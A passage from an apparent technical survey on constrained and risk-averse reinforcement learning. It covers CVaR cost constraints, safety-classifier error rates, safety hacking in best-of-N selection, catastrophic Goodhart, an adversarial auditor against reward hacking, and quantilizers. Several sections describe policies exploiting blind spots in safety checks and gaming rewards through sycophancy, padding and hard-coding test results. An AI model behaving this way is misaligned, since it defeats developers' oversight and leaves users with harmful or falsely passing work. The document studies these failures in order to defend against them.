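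Sometimes the training data contain no violations. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) handles this by giving the learner a description of the safety constraint in ordinary language. The description can cover a harm that never occurred in the data, as long as somebody thought to include it.

### Costs learned from comparisons

Safe RLHF and similar methods learn the cost from human judgements. People compare two responses, or two runs of a robot, and pick the safer one. They also label each as safe or unsafe. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, with *Ĉ* for the learned cost, the probability that people prefer the first option is

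$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C_2-\hat C_1)}}.$$

Training adjusts *Ĉ* until these probabilities match people's choices. At a cost difference of 5, people pick the safer option 99.3% of the time, and at a difference of 10, they pick it 99.995% of the time. Comparisons therefore tell us almost nothing about whether the difference should be 10 or 1,000. An insult and instructions for a nerve agent would both lose nearly every comparison with a polite answer, but a CVaR constraint depends on the difference between their costs.

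In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained agents on such costs and measured the results. They argue that the Bradley–Terry model underestimates the average true cost in navigation because it tends to learn a symmetric distribution. True costs, they say, have a long upper tail, since one collision often leads to more. The table shows the average true cost per episode, with the return in brackets.

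| Task and budget | Trained on true cost | Bradley–Terry cost | RLSF | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) | 18.5 (23.4) |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) | 34.9 (3.2) |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) | 37.5 (8.7) |

Agents trained on the Bradley–Terry cost went 20% to 35% over budget, although their training converged as if they had met it. In three running tasks with a budget of 5, the same method came closer, with costs between 4.9 and 5.9. Agents trained with RLSF, which learns a yes-or-no cost, gave up most of their reward to avoid that cost. Li and colleagues think RLSF overestimates it.

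PbCRL requires the predicted cost of an unsafe episode to exceed a positive margin rather than just zero, which stretches the upper end of the learned distribution. In the experiments that introduced PbCRL, a margin of 1 worked best, and a margin of 2 made the agents too cautious. But the margin is the same for every unsafe episode, so it can't by itself distinguish catastrophic episodes from other unsafe ones. The experiments also constrained only the mean cost. An error in the upper tail would probably matter more under a CVaR constraint, because the mean also includes all the ordinary episodes.

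### How often safety classifiers are wrong

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models as judges of harmful content on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 84.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.7% | 18.6% |
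| gpt-5.4-mini | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 24.9% | 5.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.1% | 9.8% |

Models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harm when it fell outside their documented categories, which suggests they may also miss unusual harms.

If the first three models in the table were used as yes-or-no costs at α = 0.1, they would raise enough false alarms on these items to keep CVaR at 1. Their false-alarm rates would probably be lower in everyday use, because one of the benchmarks consists of prompts chosen to look more dangerous than they are. The models are also small, and a larger one might do better.

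These rates give a missed insult the same weight as missed instructions for a weapon, so they don't show how well classifiers detect the most severe harms. Published error rates broken down by severity are hard to find. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, grades harms as minor, moderate or severe. It reports 85% accuracy for its classifier with these grades, but that figure doesn't show how often the classifier mistakes a severe harm for a minor one. It also reports a false-positive rate of 47%, which it calls low. Unless the figure is a misprint, this classifier too would fill the tail with false alarms.

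It is difficult to measure how often a classifier misses a severe harm. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of one kind of catastrophic response, testers need about 300 examples, and the classifier has to catch them all. Testers have no examples of a harm that nobody has seen yet.

### Applying CVaR to doubts about the cost

The main reply to these problems is to stop treating the written cost as certain. Developers can consider several hypotheses about the true cost, give each a probability, and apply CVaR across the hypotheses. If *J<sub>h</sub>*(π) is the policy's mean cost when hypothesis *h* is correct, the constraint becomes

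$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\;h\sim P(h\mid\text{data})}\big[J_h(\pi)\big]\ \le\ d.$$

Suppose an action costs 100 under a hypothesis with a probability of 5%, and nothing under the others. Its mean cost is 5, which is within a budget of 25. But its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 100, which exceeds the budget, so the constraint forbids the action even though nobody has seen it do harm.

This version covers uncertainty about what is harmful, but not the chance of a rare, harmful episode. The policy with a catastrophe costing 1,000 in 0.25% of episodes has a mean cost of 2.5. If the catastrophe has the same cost under every hypothesis, CVaR across hypotheses is also 2.5. To cover both risks, developers could take CVaR over episodes and hypotheses together, which gives 25 here at α = 0.1 and is never smaller than CVaR across hypotheses alone.

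Developers have to allow for errors in the safety cost as well as in the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats the reward as uncertain but assumes that any safety constraints are well specified.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates omission with a robot that must cross terrain to reach a target. Its designer writes a reward that favours dirt paths over grass. She never thinks of lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through any lava it encounters.

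Their robot instead treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes she chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. That environment had no lava, so any reward or penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour. The written reward is therefore no evidence that lava is safe. The robot samples possible true rewards that fit the evidence and picks the path that does best under the worst of them. This worst-case rule resembles CVaR with a very small α.

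In the experiments, the training maps had only dirt and grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that reasoned this way reliably avoided lava when they had a sensor reading for each type of terrain. They also entered it less often than literal robots when they had only 50 raw measurements, none of which directly identified lava. The task was much harder for both kinds of robot when a classifier first sorted all terrain into the three familiar types, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

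*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends this idea by combining rewards that designers write separately for several environments. A hazard missing from one environment may be present in another, so the combined evidence can cover more hazards.

### Balancing the average against the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replaced the worst case with CVaR. Their method, BROIL, maximises a weighted combination of the average return across hypotheses and the CVaR of that return, without requiring the CVaR to meet a fixed limit.

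One experiment concerned a factory machine whose parts are expensive to replace. Doing nothing is usually cheap, but its cost is uncertain, and the small chance that it is very high grows as the machine ages. A policy optimized only for the average return never replaced parts. With full weight on the worst 1% of hypotheses, the policy always replaced parts in the oldest state and sometimes earlier. Intermediate weights lowered the average return slightly and improved the worst-case returns a lot.

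BROIL works by linear programming, which requires a known environment with a limited number of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to neural-network policies. The adapted method, PG-BROIL, runs the policy and scores the same episodes under every hypothesis, so adding hypotheses requires more calculation but no more episodes. It then gives extra weight to the hypotheses under which the policy does worst.

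A robot-arm experiment comes closest to testing an omitted harm. The arm learned from five comparisons between demonstrations, and none of the demonstrations entered one region of the tabletop. The region was therefore good under some hypotheses and bad under others, but good on average. In the tests, it sometimes lay between the arm and its target. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 200, that the arm spent in each place.

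| Method | What it optimises | Steps in uncertain region | Steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBRL | the most likely reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX | the average over hypotheses | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| RAIL | imitation, with CVaR over chance outcomes | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| PG-BROIL | average and CVaR over hypotheses | 1.7 | 102.0 |

Bayesian REX is the fairest comparison, because PG-BROIL used the same method to infer its hypotheses. The result suggests that hedging between hypotheses reduced visits to the region without making the arm worse at its task. But the experiment used only three seeds, and the standard deviation for Bayesian REX was 35 steps. RAIL also stayed out of the region, but it rarely reached the target, so its figure may be low only because its policy was poor.

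PG-BROIL also did best in a rubbish-collecting task, where it picked up 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 1.6 for Bayesian REX. That result came from the best of the weightings Javed and colleagues tried, so it somewhat overstates how well the method would do in new tasks. Training could become unstable when nearly all the weight was on CVaR. In one navigation task, a policy trained with a fifth of the weight on the average had better average and tail performance than one trained on CVaR alone.

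### What zero means

A budget requires costs on an absolute scale, but demonstrations and comparisons mostly reveal relative costs. Adding the same constant to every option's cost under one hypothesis doesn't change the choices that hypothesis predicts, but it can change which hypotheses count as the worst and whether CVaR is within the budget of 25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed that shifting the zero point can change the path their robot chooses, and they compared several ways of setting it.

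In one of BROIL's experiments, a single demonstration on a grid suggested that red squares were worse than white ones, but it didn't cover an area where red squares offered a shortcut. With full weight on CVaR, the version that measured absolute return took the shortcut, while the version that measured return relative to the demonstrator avoided red completely. Both versions used the same hypotheses and risk level.

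### Learning constraints from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also reveal a constraint directly when the reward is known. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an expert who takes the longer of two bridges because there is a lion on the shorter one. The simulator doesn't include the lion, so an agent trained there without demonstrations would take the shorter bridge. If the agent sees the expert's detour, it can infer that something is wrong with the shorter bridge.

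The method trains a network to accept what the expert does and reject what the agent does to earn extra reward. It then retrains the agent under the resulting constraint and repeats the process. It favours the fewest constraints that explain the demonstrations. This helps avoid false alarms, but the demonstrations contain no evidence of a hazard that the expert had no reason to approach anyway. The method also produces only the single most likely set of constraints, so there is no range of hypotheses over which to compute CVaR. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a softer version that estimates the probability that a run is acceptable.

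### Disagreement between reward models

For language models, developers can get a rough set of hypotheses by training several scoring networks and seeing where their scores differ. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a common design in which several small networks share one language model's internal representation. Each network starts from different random values and stays close to them in training, which keeps the networks diverse. With 20 networks, CVaR at α = 0.05 would be the highest of the 20 costs.

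*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) penalises variance in the reward estimates rather than using CVaR. Its measure of risk fell from 0.29 to 0.05 for GPT-2 with an ensemble of reward models, but only from 0.48 to 0.41 with Gemini-1.5-Flash as the scorer. The method helped less when the uncertainty was similar for every response. It would help least with a harm that all the networks miss, because they would all rate the response as safe. This could easily happen when the networks are trained on the same judgements and share one representation.

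### The true cost must be among the hypotheses

If only one hypothesis includes a harm, CVaR depends on that hypothesis's probability just as it does on the probability of a rare catastrophe. If the hypothesis under which the action costs 100 had a probability of 0.1% instead of 5%, CVaR at α = 0.05 would be only 2, well within the budget, and if that hypothesis were left out, the harm would add nothing to CVaR.

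Approximation by sampling can also leave out a hypothesis. BROIL's experiments used 2,000 sampled rewards, and a hypothesis with a probability of one in 10,000 would be missing from about 82% of sets of that size.

More driving on dirt and grass wouldn't teach the robot how bad lava is. Its caution comes entirely from the probabilities it initially assigned to different possible rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work unless some of that probability goes to something close to the true reward. In their example, a robot sees terrain only as colour values and its reward is a weighted sum of them, so probably no choice of weights would represent what the designer wants. The robot-arm experiment avoided this difficulty because its designers had given the uncertain region its own feature, so the possible rewards could assign it different values.

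Broader hypotheses make it less likely that a harm is omitted, but they create more false alarms. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a robot that assumes anything unfamiliar might be terrible avoids even a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. A robot that found lava could ask about it before crossing, provided its sensors could tell lava from dirt.

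## Can a policy exploit an imperfect cost signal and still satisfy the constraint?

Yes, a policy can have a measured tail cost of zero and still cause harm in a large share of its episodes. Optimisation worsens the errors in the cost signal, which the previous section treated as fixed. It favours high-reward outputs among those that pass the cost check, and some of these may have a high reward because they are unsafe.

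Suppose a language model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, and a safety classifier misses 5% of those. Then 0.05% of all responses are harmful but pass the check. If a developer generates one response and shows it only if it passes, users see a harmful one about once in 2,000 times. Now the developer generates 1,000 responses to each prompt, discards those that fail, and shows the one with the highest reward score. If the missed responses always score highest, the user gets a harmful one whenever the 1,000 include at least one of them. The probability is

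$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000}\approx 0.39.$$

The classifier is as accurate as before. Users see only responses that pass it, so with a yes-or-no cost, the measured CVaR is 0 at every risk level. If a harmful response has a true cost of 1, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 has risen from about 0.005 to 1.

Reward may favour unsafe outputs. A reward model trained to recognise helpfulness may score a detailed answer to a dangerous question above a refusal. A robot may likewise reach its goal sooner by cutting a corner where its collision sensor has a blind spot. If reward were unrelated to harm, picking the highest-reward response out of 1,000 would give a harmful one only about 0.05% of the time, no more often than picking one at random.

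### When unsafe outputs win the selection

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) define safety hacking as returning an output that passes a learned safety check but violates the true safety criterion. They study the procedure in the example, with *N* samples instead of 1,000. If no sample passes, the procedure returns nothing, which doesn't count as safety hacking.

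They split the outputs that pass the check into a safe group, *A*, and an unsafe group, *B*. For each group, they consider the probability that a single sample belongs to it and has a learned reward above some level *t*. Call these probabilities *a*(*t*) and *b*(*t*). If no sample from *A* scores above *t* and at least one from *B* does, the procedure must return an unsafe output. Therefore

$$P(\text{safety hacking})\ \ge\ (1-a(t))^N-(1-a(t)-b(t))^N.$$

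Suppose one sample in 10,000 is safe and scores above 8, and one in 1,000 is unsafe, passes the check and scores above 8. With 1,000 samples, the bound gives a probability of at least 57% that an unsafe response is selected. The number of safe responses that score below 8 doesn't affect this bound.

As *N* grows, the winning score rises, so the result depends increasingly on whether safe or unsafe candidates are more common at high scores. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 if a reward level can be chosen for each *N* so that, as *N* grows, the expected number of safe samples above that level goes to zero and the expected number of unsafe ones goes to infinity. In their toy problem, which satisfies this condition, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the check, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the check correctly rejects the rest. The safe candidates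 have a higher true reward, but the reward model's errors are five times as spread out for the unsafe ones. The share of returned outputs that are unsafe rises from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192.

High average accuracy in the check and the reward model does not prevent safety hacking. Wachi and colleagues construct examples in which both average errors are arbitrarily small, yet enough samples still make safety hacking nearly certain. In the example with 0.05% missed responses, the probability reaches 95% at about 6,000 samples. A better check delays the problem, since halving the missed share would double the number of samples needed.

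### How much selection added in practice

Wachi and colleagues also ran the procedure on 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 responses to each prompt. Llama Guard 3 screened the responses for safety, a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed, and a separate classifier from HarmBench determined which were actually unsafe.

The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. An unsafe response could be returned either because every response that passed was unsafe, or because it scored higher than the safe ones that also passed. The first case became less common as the number of samples grew and accounted for only 1.6% of returned responses at 256 samples, so the second case caused the increase. Repeating the analysis with a different safety check, ShieldGemma, gave the same pattern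 but a smaller increase.

Replacing the reward model with one called Skywork, while keeping the same responses and safety decisions, reversed the trend. The unsafe share fell to 6.8% at 256 samples. This is good evidence that the ranking causes the amplification. A practical remedy may be to use a reward model that itself gives unsafe responses low scores, although a favourable trend up to 256 samples doesn't guarantee one at 10,000.

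The measured effect is much smaller than the theory allows. Selection multiplied the unsafe share by about 1.5, and most of the unsafe responses would have passed without selection. The prompts were also deliberately harmful. HarmBench's classifier makes mistakes, so some of the apparent safety hacking may be disagreement between two imperfect classifiers. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists in language models, but not that it can make a rare failure common.

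### Staying close to the reference policy

The remedy Wachi and colleagues propose is to limit how far selection can move away from random choice among the outputs that pass. They measure the distance with the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each output's probability. If a fraction κ of the outputs that pass are unsafe, and the final policy's χ² divergence from random choice is *D*, then

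$$P(\text{unsafe})\ \le\ \kappa+\sqrt{D\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}.$$

Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, clips extreme rewards and then picks outputs at random, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. The clipping keeps *D* below a fixed limit however many samples there are.

The bound is loose for rare harms. With κ at 0.05% and *D* at 1, it still allows an unsafe share of about 2.3%, more than 40 times the original level. The method also can't remove unsafe outputs that have already passed the check, and it limits selection even when the reward isn't misleading. With Skywork, whose ranking was helpful, 8.7% of the method's responses were unsafe, compared with 6.8% when picking the highest-ranked response.

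### From selection to training

The theorem about large *N* assumes that the system draws its candidates independently and checks them once, so it doesn't cover training. The upper bound still applies, because it holds for any policy whose outputs all pass the check, however developers obtained the policy.

The amplification can also carry over to a trained model. RLHF with a penalty of strength β for leaving the reference policy has a known ideal solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, where *r* is its reward. Suppose the check is enforced perfectly, so that every response that fails it is removed, and the harmful responses it misses have rewards 7.2β higher than the safe ones. Their share then rises from 0.05% to about 40%. If the gap is 14β, it rises above 99%. The trained model would give these responses on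 the first attempt, without anyone generating 1,000 candidates.

Training can reinforce the missed responses only if it samples them. At a rate of 0.05%, a run that samples 25,000 responses would contain about 12, which may be enough to start because reinforcing each one makes similar responses more frequent. Training can also move the policy gradually towards responses the reference policy almost never gives, where the check may be less accurate. Selection can't do this because it only picks from the reference policy's responses. Wachi and colleagues suspect that adaptive search would amplify errors more than independent sampling does, but they haven't tested this.

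### From a check to a CVaR constraint

A check that rejects every output with a measured cost above *d* is an almost-sure constraint on that cost, so it is at least as strict as a CVaR constraint with the same budget. Any policy that passes the check by exploiting errors in the measured cost therefore also satisfies the CVaR constraint at every α.

Penalising cost during training also pushes the policy toward the cost model's mistakes. Suppose two responses are equally harmful and earn the same reward, but the cost model scores one of them 5 too low. Training on reward minus λ times cost favours that response by 5λ, so raising λ strengthens the push toward it. Once the policy gives mostly responses that are scored too low, the measured CVaR falls below the limit and λ starts to fall.

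The amplification does make the failure easier to discover. If 39% of responses are harmful, a careful human review of ten has a 99% chance of finding at least one. This requires reviewers who don't share the classifier's blind spots, and it works less well for harms that become obvious only after someone has acted on the response. Review is also unlikely to detect a failure that training has raised from one in a billion to one in a million.

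### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

Developers who use RLHF hope to prevent such exploitation by limiting the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy. KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the new policy than under the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this limit can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not extremely rare.

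The learned reward is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true benefit and *X* is the error. Suppose that under the reference policy the reward exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*², which is a heavy tail. A new policy usually behaves like the reference policy, but gives responses with rewards above *t* with probability 10/*t*. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward. At *t* = 1,000, the new policy gives such responses in 1% of cases, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.08. At *t* = 1,000,000, it gives them in one case in 100,000, and the divergence is only about 0.00015. A policy can therefore achieve this gain in reward, or any larger one, with almost no divergence.

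A policy can't do this if the reward has a light tail. If the reward exceeded *t* with probability *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, the same strategy would have a KL divergence of about 10 for any large *t*, because high rewards would be much rarer than with a heavy tail.

In the heavy-tailed case, the average true benefit hardly changes if the true benefit has a light tail, because nearly all responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name refers to a complete loss of the intended benefit, so such a policy need not cause a catastrophe. The same example also shows that limiting KL divergence does little to restrict rare harms. At *t* = 1,000,000, the high-reward responses went from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. If they were dangerous, a system answering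 a billion queries would give about 10,000 of them, while the reference policy would probably give none.

CVaR has an advantage over the mean when a learned cost has heavy-tailed negative errors. A policy could satisfy a constraint on the mean by offsetting its harmful responses with a few hugely negative scores, as in the criticism of Safe RLHF, but CVaR at α = 0.1 excludes those scores.

Kwa and colleagues prove that policies with catastrophic Goodhart exist, but they note that ordinary training might never find them and that a bounded reward rules them out. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true benefit, weakening the penalty on KL divergence increases the true benefit without limit, although they think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

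They also tested reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found rewards that mostly looked light-tailed. To reach further into the tail of the larger model's rewards, they searched for text with an unusually high reward. A policy that gave the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. A policy could gain far more at the same divergence by favouring ordinary responses with high scores.

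But light tails don't rule out safety hacking. In Wachi and colleagues' toy problem, the reward errors followed normal distributions, which have light tails, yet the unsafe group won because its errors were more spread out than the safe group's.

### Training a detector against attacks

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested may be hard to exploit through extreme scores, but policies exploit reward models in more ordinary ways. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures three: sycophancy, where the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees; writing more than the task needs; and passing coding tests by hard-coding the expected results. The table gives the paper's figures for Llama-3.1-8B.

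| Training | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Gamed coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| RLHF | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| RLHF with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on attacks | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

RLHF sharply increased all three behaviours, and the KL penalty and the averaged reward models undid only part of the increase. Gaming and real skill can rise together, as ordinary RLHF also raised the share of coding problems the model solved on hidden tests from 31.6% to 37.1%. The share reached 38.4% under ARA.

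ARA trains two networks against each other. The first, the Hacker, is a language model that looks for responses with high reward. The second, the Auditor, looks at the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker also gets reward for fooling the Auditor, which keeps learning from the attacks that succeed. Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train the final model on

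$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\times A^{\gamma},$$

where *R* is the original reward, *A* is the Auditor's estimate, and γ sets how severely the method punishes suspicion. (This assumes positive rewards, since multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.) On a test set in which genuine responses and exploits had almost the same average reward, the Auditor gave the genuine ones 0.89 on average and the exploits 0.21.

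The comparison with the retrained reward model is the most informative because both methods used the Hacker's attacks. It suggests that a separate detector helps more than extra training data alone. But the Auditor stays fixed during the final training, and Beigi and colleagues rely on the argument that this training searches for exploits less intensively than the Hacker did. That might not hold for a longer run or a more capable policy. The Auditor also misclassified between 4% and 9% of responses. If the exploits it missed had the highest rewards, optimisation would favour them, just as it favours unsafe responses that a safety check misses.

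The method also depends on training the Auditor with the kinds of attack it will face. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length could barely recognise coding exploits, and one trained on coding did little better on the other two. A harm that the Hacker never produced would be even harder to recognise. Developers could use an Auditor to protect a cost signal by raising the cost assigned to suspicious responses, but the experiments covered only rewards.

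### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Another approach is to assume only that the learned reward, though wrong, is correlated with the true one. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every possible true reward that has a correlation of *r* with the learned reward on the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. They look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across these rewards.

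Let *m* be the policy's average learned reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and let *D* again be the χ² divergence between the two policies. On the same scale for the true reward, the improvement over the reference policy is at least

$$r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D-m^2}.$$

The first term counts part of the gain in learned reward, and the second subtracts what the policy might lose by leaving the region where the correlation holds. With *r* = 0.6, a policy that gains 2 standard deviations at a divergence of 5 has a guaranteed improvement of 0.4. At a divergence of 13, the same gain gives −1.2, so the policy might be worse than the reference.

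A high correlation isn't enough without the second term. If the classifier in the opening example raises no false alarms, its verdicts on the reference policy's responses have a correlation of about 0.97 with true harm. The policy that picks the best of 1,000 is still unsafe 39% of the time, and its χ² divergence is over 300.

In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a gardening game and RLHF, the method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that penalises divergence but treats the given reward as correct. This is expected because the method trains directly for the worst case. Its true rewards also remained competitive, which is a more useful result. However, Liu and colleagues excluded from the worst-case calculation any runs that reached situations the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. They reported separately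 how often such runs occurred.

Developers also have to choose *r* without knowing the true reward, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do so. They tried several values and picked the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen *r* ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in insulin dosing. A good return under an assumed correlation isn't evidence that the assumption is right. If *r* is too high, the guarantee may not cover the true reward, and if it is too low, the policy stays so close to the reference policy that it gains little. The guarantee also covers only the average true reward, not its tail.

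### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers need no assumption about how the measured and true costs are related. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, describes a quantilizer as an agent that picks a random action from the top *q* fraction of some base distribution, ranked by expected utility. For example, if the base distribution is what a human might do and *q* = 0.1, the agent takes a random action from the best tenth of that distribution.

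No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. For every non-negative cost *H*, with *Q* for the quantilizer and *P* for the base distribution, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[H]\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_q^{P}(H)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[H].$$

The first inequality follows from the second definition of CVaR, as a worst case over changes in likelihood. Because the bound holds for every cost, it covers harms that nobody has thought of or that the cost model can't detect. The designers only need to know that the base distribution rarely causes them. Taylor also proved that quantilizers have the highest expected utility of all strategies with this guarantee.

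In the opening example, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, choosing among the responses that pass the check, would give a harmful one at most about 0.5% of the time. Picking the best of ten gives nearly the same bound, because choosing among *N* samples can't make any response more than *N* times as likely. Developers who select among samples can therefore limit the risk in a similar way by keeping *N* small.

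For rare outputs, a cap on likelihood is much stricter than a limit on χ² or KL divergence. The table shows how much the probability of a harmful group of outputs could rise under each.

| Probability under the reference policy | At most 10 times as likely | χ² divergence at most 1 | KL divergence at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 20% |
| one in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

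The guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. To keep the probability of a catastrophe below one in a million with *q* = 0.01, the base distribution must cause one less than once in 100 million actions. Testers would need about 300 million trials without a failure to confirm this. Human behaviour is one candidate for the base distribution, but a model trained to imitate people may not match them closely enough to achieve a rate that low.

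The cap also weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If it quantilizes each action separately with *q* = 0.1, a harmful pair can become 100 times as likely, and a harmful sequence of ten can become ten billion times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but the agent must then choose a complete plan in advance, including its response to each event. If harm simply adds up over separate actions, the factor stays at ten, but designers must then assume that no combination of individually harmless actions is dangerous.

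Carey (2019) notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the overall guarantee also requires a limit on how much benefit the measured reward leaves out. Suppose 90% of a person's actions have an unmeasured benefit of 1 and the other 10% have an unmeasured harm of 9. These cancel on average, so the person's behaviour looks acceptable. If the harmful 10% also have the highest measured reward, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes only harmful actions. The bound on harm still holds, since 9 is ten times the person's average harm of 0.9, but the quantilizer no longer takes the beneficial actions that offset the harm.

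Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with misleading rewards, by training agents to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations. In all three games, the quantilizers got better true scores than agents that maximised the misleading reward. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations in only one game, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two. Pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied, was one of the games where they did worse. The agents imitated imperfectly, so they didn't have exactly the distribution that the theory assumes.

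Even an ideal quantilizer gives up much of the benefit of optimisation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that making a system optimise less strongly restricts all its planning, and does not expect the safety gained to be worth the loss in performance. If the base distribution produces a correct proof of a hard theorem once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 produces it at most once in ten million. The method limits brilliant outputs in the same way as dangerous ones because it cannot distinguish between them.
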